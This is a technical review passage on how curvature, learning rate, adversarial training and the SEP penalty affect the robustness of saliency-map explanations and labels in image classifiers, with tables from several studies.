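Hessian penalties make training slower, so Mehrpanah and colleagues looked for a way to lower curvature without one. They argue that ordinary stochastic gradient descent lowers curvature if the learning rate η, which scales each weight update, is large enough. Their argument has three steps.

1. A large learning rate rules out sharp minima over the weights. Suppose the loss is ½aw² for a single weight w. Each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηa, so w shrinks towards the minimum only if the curvature a is below 2/η. Wu and Su (2023) proved a corresponding limit for networks trained with a squared loss.
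2. Low sensitivity to the weights implies low sensitivity to the image. The first layer multiplies the image by a weight matrix, so a suitable change in the matrix has the same effect as a change in the image. If small changes in the weights barely affect the output, small changes in the image cannot affect it much either, up to a factor that depends on the sizes of the image and the weights.
3. Combining the two gives an upper limit on the input curvature that is proportional to 1/η, provided that the factor from the previous step does not fall as η rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked this condition on a small MNIST network.

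The argument approximates curvature from first derivatives, so the limit applies to the length of the input gradient. The approximation leaves out the curvature of the class scores themselves. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this contributes little when the network is nearly certain of its label, but the network may be less certain when an image is under attack.

They tested the idea on ImageNette with a ResNet50 and a ViT-B/16 transformer. For the ResNet50, they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, which in the single-weight example lowers the maximum curvature from 400 to 4. Training diverges at much higher rates. The same approach made the transformer unstable, so they used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classification layer. The baseline transformer used 0.001 throughout. They used no weight decay and stopped training at a fixed training loss so that the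 networks fitted the data about equally well.

Sensitivity here is the farthest an attack can move a map when maps are scaled to length 1. It is 0 if the map's direction stays the same, about 1.4 if the new direction is perpendicular to the old one, and 2 if it is reversed. The table shows averages over 500 images, with the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability as the map.

| Training | ResNet50: accuracy / sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy / sensitivity |
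|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% / 0.61 | 67% / 0.11 |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% / 0.10 | 63% / 0.07 |
| Smoother activation after training | 10% / 0.00 | 59% / 0.06 |
| Gradient-length penalty | 84% / 0.11 | 74% / 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% / 0.21 | 68% / 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% / 0.30 | 66% / 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% / 0.10 | 73% / 0.07 |

(Sharpness-aware minimisation trains against the small change in the weights that raises the loss most, and so favours minima that are flat over the weights.)

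A larger learning rate reduced the ResNet50's sensitivity by more than 80 per cent and improved its accuracy by six points. The gradient-length penalty did about as well but made training roughly four times slower. The transformer's maps were already steady by this measure, so they improved less.

The adversarial training in this comparison was very weak. For the ResNet50, the training perturbation was at most 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the usual limit of 8/255. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose settings partly for their accuracy on clean images, which favours weak adversarial training. So the result does not show that a large learning rate protects explanations better than the adversarial training in earlier sections.

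The attack on the maps may also be too weak. It ran for ten steps, compared with 300 in the work of Ghorbani and colleagues. Mehrpanah and colleagues also attack the ReLU network without first replacing ReLU with softplus. The attack can still use second derivatives because the map explains a log-probability, and the final softmax gives the network some curvature. But these derivatives contain no information about the kinks, where the map jumps, so the attack may miss perturbations that cross them. The attack also penalises changes in the network's output only very lightly and does not strictly require the label to stay the same.

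Results on smaller datasets were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered a ResNet18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 for the gradient map but raised it from 0.11 to 0.14 for Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training lowered both, to 0.18 and 0.07. On STL-10, which has few labelled training images, a small transformer's sensitivity hardly changed for the gradient map (0.69 to 0.65) and rose from 0.38 to 0.53 for Grad-CAM. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, since their theory concerns the training data and may not hold for new images.

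### Why attention maps often do not benefit

The same change in training often made the transformer's attention maps less stable. On ImageNette, the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35. The sensitivity of the last layer's attention map stayed at 0.14.

Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to entropy, the evenness of the attention weights. The baseline's average entropy was 5.26, close to the maximum of about 5.27 for an image's 196 patches. Its attention maps were steady largely because they weighted all patches almost equally. The large learning rate lowered the entropy to 5.03, which made the maps more selective but also let an attacker change them more.

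Entropy sets an upper limit on this change, but the actual change can be much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the sensitivity of a small transformer's last-layer attention from 0.91 to 0.00, even though rollout became slightly less stable. The networks' reported entropies were almost identical, so entropy as measured there cannot explain the difference.

To test the role of normalisation, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with attention weights that need not add up to one. With the GELU activation, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the last-layer map from 0.47 to 0.33 and that of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. But the sensitivity of a map that multiplies attention by gradients rose from 0.73 to 1.01. Four alternatives to GELU showed no benefit, so removing the normalisation is not enough.

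### What happened to the labels

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) did not change the classifier. If their smoothed map counts as an explanation of that classifier, then explanation robustness can improve without any change in classification robustness.

The effect on adversarial accuracy is unknown for the networks trained to have lower curvature, but there is some reason to expect a gain. Dombrowski and colleagues note that their Hessian penalty resembles one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2019 to defend labels. By the learning-rate argument, the length of the input gradient is also limited, and that length affects how fast an attacker can raise the loss. The nearest direct evidence is still Huang and colleagues' Hessian-penalised network, whose labels and maps both became harder to change.

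The 120 penalised CIFAR-10 networks would have allowed a much better test than a comparison of five training methods. Many have similar clean accuracy but very different curvature, so attacking their predicted labels with PGD would show whether adversarial accuracy rises with map correlation. The link between low curvature and steady maps also appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results for SEP, which are based on distance to another image's map instead of stability.

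## The explanation-loss landscape as classification robustness rises

Adversarial training makes the classification loss flatter around each image. Chen and colleagues expected that networks with more robust saliency maps would likewise have a flatter explanation-loss landscape. They trained a series of networks with increasing classification robustness and plotted the explanation loss around test images. The final explanation loss rose along with adversarial accuracy, but the plotted curves did not become visibly flatter.

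### Why a flat classification loss protects the label

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the flattening directly. They took ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and trained them for a few more epochs on attacked images. Before and after this extra training, they estimated the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 test images by comparing gradients a short distance apart, which also captures the kinks of a ReLU network. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large in the original networks, and the extra training greatly reduced the curvature.

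The success of simple attacks also indicates how flat the loss is. If the loss is almost linear around an image, one gradient step finds nearly the best perturbation, and further steps add little. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network's accuracy was 38.0 per cent against a one-step attack and 0.2 per cent against 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0 and 56.9 per cent.

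To see why curvature matters, take a classifier with two classes. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the gradient of the loss, and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. If the loss is approximately quadratic near the image, a perturbation of length r can raise it by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower limit on the length of any successful perturbation:

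r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the limit is 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.2 when ν = 40. The limit approaches 1 as ν approaches zero.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far an attacker needs to move the image, by moving it along the direction of greatest curvature. The two limits coincide when the gradient points in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it. Two random directions in a space of this size would have a cosine of about 0.02.

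Adversarial training changes many properties of a network, so lower curvature could be a side effect. To test this, they replaced the attacked images with a penalty called CURE:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ℓ is the classification loss, z is a unit vector along the signs of its gradient, and h is a small distance. The penalty is large when the gradient changes quickly along z, which is usually a direction of high curvature. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.0 to 36.3 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training. For a larger network, the figures were 41.4 and 45.8 per cent. Reducing curvature therefore produced most of the robustness that adversarial training did. Higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings could explain the remaining gap.

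### Limits of the link

Curvature is better at distinguishing robust networks from ordinary ones than at ranking robust networks against each other. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), adversarial training and a penalty on the gradient's length each reduced a normalised measure of curvature more than a thousandfold. The adversarially trained network had slightly higher curvature than the penalised one, but its adversarial accuracy was also higher, at about 56 per cent compared with 52 per cent.

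Curvature can also rise during adversarial training. *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization* (Li and Spratling, 2022) tracked the size of the input gradient and the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues during training to explain robust overfitting, in which adversarial accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images.

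1. Training on attacked images works partly as a penalty on the gradients that the attack exploits.
2. As the landscape becomes more curved, the training attack finds less damaging perturbations, so the penalty weakens.
3. The gradients can then grow, which makes the overfitting worse.

Large derivatives do not always make a classifier equally vulnerable, because their effects can partly cancel. Suppose that raising either of two pixels by 1 adds 1 to the loss, but raising both also subtracts 1 through their mixed second derivative. The sizes of the three effects add up to 3, but if neither pixel can change by more than 1, an attacker can add at most 1 to the loss. Li and Spratling call this gradient conflict and say it is common in practice.

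A loss surface can also look flat around an image whose label is easy to change. Suppose the true class leads its only rival by 3 points, and some allowed perturbation would leave it 1 point behind. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no labels, so the same perturbation still works. But the lead is now 300, and the classification loss, log(1 + e^(−lead)), is so close to zero that 32-bit arithmetic can round both the loss and its gradient to zero. The surface then looks flat until the lead is almost gone, three quarters of the way along the perturbation. PGD has no gradient to follow and may fail to find the perturbation.

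This is an example of gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients. A related failure occurs in adversarial training with a one-step attack. Li and Spratling describe how accuracy against one-step attacks can rise to 100 per cent while accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to zero. The surface becomes highly curved, so the single step misses the damaging perturbations.

Robustness to random noise does not rule out masking. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) examines methods that keep a network's class scores small. These methods reduced the scale of the loss surface and improved robustness to random noise, although earlier work had found that such methods distort the surface.

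Attacks that do not use gradients can often expose gradient masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran such an attack on the larger CURE network, which was 44.5 per cent accurate under it and 41.1 per cent accurate under 100-step PGD. If the network had been masking its gradients, the gradient-free attack would probably have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

TRADES, the method that Chen and colleagues use for their series of networks, sometimes fails this test. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR, using identical settings but different random seeds. One network had an accuracy of 24.4 per cent under 10-step PGD and 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. Another had 28.7 per cent under PGD but only 10.4 per cent under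 AutoAttack. The second network's loss surface was highly jagged when plotted along two directions, the signs of the gradient and a random direction.

### Choosing the pairs of images

Chen and colleagues attack 22,350 ordered pairs, about one in 4,500 of those in the CIFAR-10 test set. Even so, testing seven networks takes more than 156,000 attacks.

They form the ten clusters by running k-means, an algorithm that groups data around central points, on the output of the ResNet18 layer just before the classification layer. The clustering does not use class labels. They then take the 15 images closest to the centre of each cluster.

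The saving comes from using 150 images, so a random sample of the same size would save just as much. Clustering is meant to make the sample more representative by grouping images with similar explanations and drawing equally from each group. Chen and colleagues illustrate the grouping with two images from different classes that fall in the same cluster and have similar maps.

The clusters come from the ResNet18's internal features, so another network's saliency maps may not group the images in the same way.

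The 22,350 pairs are not independent because they are drawn from only 150 images. An image with an unusual map affects 298 pairs, 149 as the victim and 149 as the target, so the precision of the average depends largely on the number of images. Images near the cluster centres may also be more typical than the rest of the test set. But every network is tested on the same pairs, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the absolute figures.

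### Seven networks with increasing robustness

Chen and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer for 25 epochs at each of seven values of the TRADES weight α. They used Gradient × Input to produce the explanations and the 2019 method of Dombrowski and colleagues to attack them. The fall in the table is the starting loss minus the final loss.

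| α | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Starting explanation loss (×10⁻⁷) | Final explanation loss (×10⁻⁷) | Fall under attack (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.08% | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 4.169 |
| 0.5 | 75.60% | 23.57% | 16.635 | 10.640 | 5.995 |
| 1 | 72.63% | 28.31% | 17.271 | 10.946 | 6.325 |
| 2 | 69.56% | 31.77% | 17.290 | 10.965 | 6.325 |
| 4 | 65.63% | 33.28% | 18.004 | 11.293 | 6.711 |
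| 5 | 64.50% | 33.98% | 18.278 | 11.469 | 6.809 |
| 10 | 60.26% | 34.87% | 18.643 | 11.592 | 7.051 |

Adversarial accuracy and final explanation loss rise together at every step, so by Chen and colleagues' measure, the two kinds of robustness are positively correlated in this experiment. They accept this and say that a higher α improves both within a certain range.

Most of the change comes from introducing adversarial training: raising α from 0 to 0.5 accounts for 82 per cent of the total rise in final loss and 68 per cent of the rise in adversarial accuracy. Between 0.5 and 10, adversarial accuracy rises by almost half, from 23.57 to 34.87 per cent, but the final loss rises by only 9 per cent. Between 1 and 2, adversarial accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points while the final loss hardly changes. Chen and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs,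 so small differences like this one could be noise.

The perfect agreement in rank is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven networks differ only in one setting, α. Clean accuracy falls at every step, so its rank correlation with the final loss is also perfect, but in the opposite direction. Any other property that changes steadily with α would also correlate perfectly in rank with the final loss.

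Gradient masking could have inflated the adversarial accuracies at low α. Chen and colleagues measure them with 10-step PGD, the attack that overstated robustness in the unstable TRADES networks. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found the problem in one of six runs with a weight of 1 and in none with a weight of 3 or 6. On CIFAR-100, with a weight of 3, it affected none of ten runs with batches of 512 images but all ten with batches of 128. Chen and colleagues use even smaller batches, of 64, but their architecture and optimiser are different. If masking inflated only the figures for α = 0.5 and 1, the true rise in adversarial accuracy from those settings to α = 10 would be larger than the table indicates, and the general pattern would probably hold.

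### Why the starting loss rises

The starting loss mainly measures how much the maps of different images differ from one another. If we ignore the small random perturbation at the start of the attack, the average starting loss over all ordered pairs is exactly twice the variance of the 150 maps around their mean. The starting loss rises by 80 per cent from α = 0 to α = 10.

More concentrated maps could explain part of this increase. For example, if two images have four-pixel maps whose entries add up to 1, the squared distance between the maps is 1 when they are (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½), but 2 when they are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Chen and colleagues' example maps suggest that an adversarially trained network relies on only a few pixels, which agrees with the sparsity measured in other studies. However, Chen and colleagues do not report the sparsity of the seven TRADES networks,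 so the size of this effect is unknown.

A larger starting loss can also make the loss fall further under attack, even if the maps are no easier to move. Suppose an attacker can move a map 1 unit straight towards its target. If the target is 3 units away, the squared distance falls by 5, from 9 to 4. If the target is 4 units away, the squared distance falls by 7, from 16 to 9.

This accounts for much of the growth in the table. Taking square roots of the average losses gives a rough idea of the distances, although the root of an average is not the average of the roots. On this basis, the attack brings the map about 25 per cent further towards its target at α = 10 than at α = 0, while the fall in squared distance is 69 per cent greater. (As a share of the starting loss, the fall is slightly smaller at α = 10, at 38 against 40 per cent.)

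### What the plots can detect

Chen and colleagues examine the landscape by adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the victim image and plotting the average explanation loss over all the pairs. The curves for networks with a higher α start higher, but their shapes show no clear difference. A separate plot comparing ordinary training with the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues gives the same result.

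Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks have more robust explanations because their explanation loss starts high, not because the landscape is flat. They later call flatness "the wrong lever for explanations" in a summary. The table supports their claim about the starting loss, since the attack removes more loss from the robust networks but still leaves them with a higher final loss. The evidence for their claim about flatness is weaker.

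One difficulty is that the height of the explanation loss affects its slope. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the map with respect to the pixels, the gradient of the explanation loss is

2Jᵀ ( I(x_v) − I(x_t) )

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. If the difference between the two maps doubles and J stays the same, the slope doubles as well. Networks whose maps lie further apart will therefore tend to have steeper explanation-loss landscapes, even if a given perturbation moves their maps no further. Under this measure, a rise in explanation robustness that comes from a higher starting loss would not be expected to flatten the landscape.

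The plots would not show this slope in any case. An attacker always chooses the downhill direction, but the plots use random directions, which are as likely to lead downhill as uphill. The effect of the slope therefore largely cancels when the loss is averaged over many pairs.

Averaging over random directions also hides strong curvature in a few directions. Suppose that one of the 3,072 eigenvalues of the explanation-loss Hessian is 1,000 and the rest are zero. Moving the image 0.1 along that eigenvector adds 5 to the loss, apart from the effect of the slope. Moving it 0.1 in a random direction adds only 0.0016 on average. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found just a few large eigenvalues for the classification loss of ordinary networks, but the explanation loss of the TRADES networks could have a different pattern. The plots cannot show which pattern it has, although Chen and colleagues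 do calculate Hessian eigenvalues when they study SEP.

Random noise can still reveal a large change in curvature. Chen and colleagues also used it to plot the classification loss, which was clearly flatter for the adversarially trained network. If adversarial training had flattened the explanation loss to a similar degree, the same method would probably have shown it. They could easily have missed a smaller change, because they judged flatness by eye and did not report a measurement.

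The curves may also show how stable explanations are under random noise. If noise moves the victim's map in directions unrelated to the target, the average explanation loss rises by the average squared distance the map moves. The rise then reflects stability separately from the differences between images, which are reflected in the starting height. Bhusal and colleagues measured this kind of stability with structural similarity instead of squared distance and found that adversarial training improved it. Reporting the rise at a fixed noise level for each α would reveal whether the TRADES networks follow the same pattern.

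A plot would need to include the direction of an actual attack to show what an attacker can exploit. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots the classification loss as a test image moves along an adversarial perturbation and a random direction. The surface for TRADES is smooth and flat. For the explanation loss, the corresponding direction would be the perturbation that the explanation attack finds for each pair of images.

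## SEP: changing the explanation loss while holding adversarial accuracy

In the TRADES networks, adversarial accuracy and final explanation loss rose together, but a single setting controlled both. To separate them, Chen and colleagues designed SEP (Separate Explanation Robustness via PGD), a training method that acts on the saliency maps and leaves the classification part of training unchanged. On the small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (the ConvNet), SEP changed the final explanation loss by a factor of six while adversarial accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. Most of their other experiments gave similar results, but adversarial accuracy sometimes changed considerably, and some of the published figures are inconsistent.

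### The algorithm

SEP adds one term to the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues:

L_SEP = L_AT + λ ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖²

L_AT is the adversarial training loss, ζ is random noise, and the weight λ can be positive or negative. Each batch of training images goes through four steps.

1. Draw ζ from a standard Gaussian distribution, with a separate value for every input value.
2. Use ten-step PGD to find perturbed images with a high classification loss.
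3. Compute the adversarial training loss, and add λ times the squared change in the saliency map under the noise.
4. Update the weights so as to lower the total.

With λ = 0, this is plain adversarial training. The PGD in the name refers to the attack on the labels, since SEP does not attack the maps during training. Chen and colleagues explain that a positive λ flattens the explanation-loss landscape (SEP-pos) and a negative λ sharpens it (SEP-neg).

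SEP-pos uses λ = 50,000. For SEP-neg on CIFAR-10, λ is −3,000 for the ConvNet, −1,900 for ResNet18 and Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels in each layer), and −1,250 for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. The negative weights are probably smaller in magnitude because SEP-neg is harder to control. SEP-pos can only reduce the squared change in the maps to zero, whereas SEP-neg can keep lowering the training loss by making the maps more erratic. In one ResNet18, the starting explanation loss reached 8,282.990 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times its value after adversarial training alone.

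Replacing the noise with a targeted explanation attack would take much more computation. Every step of the attack needs a new map and its derivatives, and training would have to repeat the attack for every batch, whereas one draw of noise needs only one extra map. The attack would also need a target image for each training image. Using noise also helps test the correlation, because the search for damaging perturbations is the same in SEP-pos, SEP-neg and the baseline. In most earlier methods that trained for steady maps, the search itself could have explained the gain in adversarial accuracy.

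### What the penalty does to the maps

SEP-pos is closely related to the Hessian penalty of Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues when the explanation is the plain gradient map and the noise is small. Noise ζ with standard deviation σ changes the gradient by about Hζ, where H is the Hessian of the class score, so the average squared change is σ² times the squared Hessian norm in their penalty. Lowering the penalty therefore lowers the curvature of the score.

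Lower curvature also makes the maps of different images more alike. The gradients at two images differ by the sum of the small changes in the gradient along the line between them, and H determines each change. At zero curvature, the classifier is linear, and its starting and final explanation losses are both zero. SEP-pos moves a network toward zero curvature, which would explain why it lowers the distance to another image's map even though the penalty never compares two images.

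Gradient × Input, the default map, behaves differently because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which the noise also changes. For a linear score with weights wᵢ, the entry for pixel i changes from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢ(xᵢ + ζᵢ), so the average penalty is σ²‖w‖². With this map, SEP-pos therefore penalises the length of the gradient as well as its rate of change.

These formulas apply to maps in their raw units, but the size of the reported losses suggests that Chen and colleagues rescale each map so that its entries add up to 1, then average the squared differences over the pixels. In a map of n pixels, a typical entry would then be about 1/n and a typical squared difference about 1/n², which is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels per image) and 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ for TinyImageNet (4,096 pixels). The ordinary ConvNets have starting losses of similar size, 10.375 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.966 × 10⁻⁷. If the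 maps are rescaled this way, SEP has to change the relative importance of the pixels to change the losses, because multiplying every entry by the same factor would have no effect.

Such small distances would also explain the large values of λ, because a squared change of 10 × 10⁻⁷ multiplied by 50,000 adds only 0.05 to the training loss.

The noise may be much larger than the perturbations in an attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the standard Gaussian noise is added without scaling, its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 55, while perturbations within the attack budget have a length of at most 1.74. The penalty would then compare the image's map with the map of something close to pure noise. This comparison would reveal little about the landscape near the image, but the penalty would still tend to make all the maps alike.

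### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table uses Gradient × Input maps, and the losses are in units of 10⁻⁷. Chen and colleagues give no clean accuracy for ImageNet.

| Network | Training | Starting loss | Final loss | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 10.375 | 6.206 | 79.08% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 16.913 | 6.906 | 64.85% | 35.11% |
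| | SEP-pos | 3.565 | 1.269 | 64.94% | 35.25% |
| | SEP-neg | 19.002 | 7.590 | 64.56% | 34.86% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 13.982 | 6.130 | 81.32% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 31.959 | 21.879 | 67.22% | 29.09% |
| | SEP-pos | 11.962 | 7.958 | 66.68% | 29.69% |
| | SEP-neg | 70.159 | 36.276 | 39.17% | 29.32% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 17.920 | 8.029 | 85.47% | 0.16% |
| | Adversarial | 41.513 | 27.136 | 60.01% | 24.22% |
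| | SEP-pos | 26.343 | 16.217 | 59.87% | 24.89% |
| | SEP-neg | 43.278 | 27.575 | 60.15% | 25.08% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 14.797 | 6.551 | 77.48% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 21.502 | 13.223 | 51.51% | 23.81% |
| | SEP-pos | 14.756 | 7.907 | 49.91% | 23.27% |
| | SEP-neg | 26.811 | 16.420 | 35.43% | 15.30% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Ordinary | 114.70 | 63.52 | not reported | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 1,281.71 | 742.43 | not reported | 19.36% |
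| | SEP-pos | 287.64 | 156.16 | not reported | 17.63% |
| | SEP-neg | 1,427.33 | 905.25 | not reported | 17.44% |

The ConvNet results separate explanation loss from adversarial accuracy most clearly. Compared with adversarial training, SEP-pos cut the final explanation loss by 82 per cent and SEP-neg raised it by 10 per cent, while adversarial accuracy differed by at most 0.39 points across the three methods. SEP-pos ended with a lower loss than the ordinary network, whose labels all change under attack. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the SEP-pos network's explanations are much less robust than the ordinary network's, although its labels are much more robust.

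Chen and colleagues note that differences in final loss come mainly from differences in starting loss. On the ConvNet, the attack removed 59 per cent of the starting loss after adversarial training, 64 per cent after SEP-pos and 60 per cent after SEP-neg.

They ran the same comparison on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 with all four architectures, and on TinyImageNet with the ConvNet and ResNet18. Together with the table, this makes 19 combinations of dataset and architecture. In all 19, the final loss is lowest for SEP-pos, higher for adversarial training and highest for SEP-neg. The size of the effect varies widely. SEP-pos lowered the final loss by 9 per cent on TinyImageNet with the ConvNet and by 95 per cent on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet18. SEP-neg raised it by 1 per cent on MNIST with Wide ResNet and by a factor of 18 on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet18.

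In 12 of the 19 combinations, both versions of SEP kept adversarial accuracy within one point of adversarial training. If explanation robustness and classification robustness were positively correlated, SEP-neg should have higher adversarial accuracy than SEP-pos, because SEP-neg ends with a higher explanation loss. SEP-neg had the higher accuracy in 8 combinations and SEP-pos in 11, so neither was consistently higher.

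The comparison with ordinary training is less favourable to the view that explanation robustness and classification robustness are independent. In 12 of the 19 combinations, the final loss was higher after SEP-pos than after ordinary training, even though SEP-pos is designed to lower it. Adversarial training therefore usually comes with a higher final loss, and SEP-pos often removes only part of the increase.

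### Varying the weight

A sweep over λ on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet shows how abruptly the effect sets in.

| λ | Starting loss (×10⁻⁷) | Final loss (×10⁻⁷) | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3.565 | 1.269 | 64.94% | 35.25% |
| 10,000 | 15.436 | 5.870 | 64.39% | 35.18% |
| 10 | 17.646 | 6.819 | 64.45% | 35.02% |
| 0 | 16.913 | 6.206 (6.906 elsewhere) | 64.85% | 35.11% |
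| −100 | 17.820 | 6.934 | 64.67% | 35.14% |
| −3,000 | 19.002 | 7.590 | 64.56% | 34.86% |

Raising λ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the starting loss by 9 per cent. A further rise to 50,000 lowered it by another 77 per cent. Adversarial accuracy hardly changed at any point.

The sweep also gives a rough idea of how much training runs vary, which Chen and colleagues do not report. If the penalty has the scale suggested above, a weight of 10 or −100 barely changes the training loss, so the three middle networks are nearly repeats of the same training. Their starting losses still differ by 5 per cent. Chance cannot explain the effect of SEP-pos, but it could partly explain the effect of SEP-neg on the ConvNet, because the SEP-neg network's starting loss is only 7 per cent above the highest of these three.

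Longer training does not remove the separation. When Chen and colleagues trained the SEP-pos ConvNet for 100 epochs instead of 25, adversarial accuracy rose from 35.25 to 36.50 per cent, while the final loss fell from 1.605 to 1.339 × 10⁻⁷. They take this as further evidence against a positive correlation. But the penalty on changes in the map was active throughout, so longer training should lower the loss.

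### Adding SEP to TRADES

Chen and colleagues then replaced Madry and colleagues' adversarial training with TRADES, at two values of α. Each cell gives the ConvNet's final loss, in units of 10⁻⁷, followed by its adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 10.965 / 28.31% | 11.470 / 33.98% |
| TRADES with SEP-pos | 2.296 / 28.20% | 2.285 / 33.85% |
| TRADES with SEP-neg | 11.662 / 28.34% | 12.424 / 34.07% |

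This small experiment is among the best evidence in the study because it varies the two influences separately. Raising α adds almost six points of adversarial accuracy in every row, but with SEP-pos the final loss stays the same. Within each column, SEP changes the final loss by a factor of five and leaves adversarial accuracy almost unchanged. The SEP-pos network at α = 5 has higher adversarial accuracy than the SEP-neg network at α = 1, and less than a fifth of its final loss. Suitable values of α and λ can therefore reverse the correlation among adversarially trained networks.

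### Changing the explanation method

SEP might only have altered the Gradient × Input maps it trained on, so Chen and colleagues attacked two other kinds of map on the same CIFAR-10 networks. With plain gradients, the ConvNet's final loss, in units of 10⁻⁷, was 1.901 after SEP-pos and 9.513 after SEP-neg. With Integrated Gradients, it was 2.404 and 10.923. ResNet18 also kept a large gap, with 5.903 against 33.176 for plain gradients and 6.720 against 38.433 for Integrated Gradients. All three methods use the same derivatives of the class score, so some transfer between them is unsurprising.

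Changing the method during training produced less regular results. The table lists the final loss, then the adversarial accuracy, for networks that Chen and colleagues trained and attacked with the same kind of map, again on CIFAR-10.

| Map and network | Adversarial training | SEP-pos | SEP-neg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ConvNet | 8.705 / 35.11% | 0.503 / 29.68% | 9.290 / 29.56% |
| Gradient, ResNet18 | 18.215 / 29.09% | 6.604 / 37.69% | 7,236.182 / 32.28% |
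| Guided Backpropagation, ConvNet | 8.813 / 35.11% | 0.506 / 33.57% | 9.110 / 33.78% |
| Guided Backpropagation, ResNet18 | 18.311 / 29.09% | 7.593 / 30.64% | 18.940 / 30.72% |

With gradient maps, both versions of SEP lower the ConvNet's adversarial accuracy by about 5.5 points. Their accuracies differ by at most 0.12 points, even though their final losses differ by a factor of 18. The drop seems to come from adding the penalty at all, whether it raises or lowers the explanation loss.

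### Curvature of the explanation loss

SEP-pos should flatten the explanation-loss landscape and SEP-neg should sharpen it. Chen and colleagues test this using the 20 largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian. They report that this curvature analysis confirms that SEP's effect comes from the landscape and not from a change in accuracy.

This is better evidence than the plots along random directions, because the largest eigenvalues cannot disappear in an average over thousands of flat directions. But the eigenvalues also depend on how far apart the maps are. If a training method multiplied every map's deviation from the average map by 2.3 and changed nothing else, the explanation loss between any two images and every eigenvalue of its Hessian would rise by a factor of 5.3. The starting losses of the ConvNets trained with SEP-neg and SEP-pos differ by this same factor. Larger eigenvalues for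 SEP-neg could therefore reflect either larger differences between maps or a sharper landscape. Dividing each eigenvalue by the starting loss would remove the effect of map differences.

SEP therefore changes the starting loss and the curvature together, so the experiments cannot establish which one determines the final loss. They do show that a flat explanation-loss landscape does not guarantee a high final loss. Results on Chen and colleagues' own measure contradict their expectation, adopted by analogy with classification, that robust explanations need a flat landscape.

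### The conclusion that Chen and colleagues draw

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanation robustness and classification robustness have no inherent relationship, and that a strong correlation between them may not exist. They treat defending a model's predictions and defending its explanations as separate goals, and argue that saliency maps need their own protection.

If final explanation loss measures explanation robustness, the SEP experiments are strong evidence against a necessary link between explanation robustness and classification robustness. A few networks with equally robust classifications but very different final explanation losses are enough to provide that evidence, and SEP produces them on several datasets.

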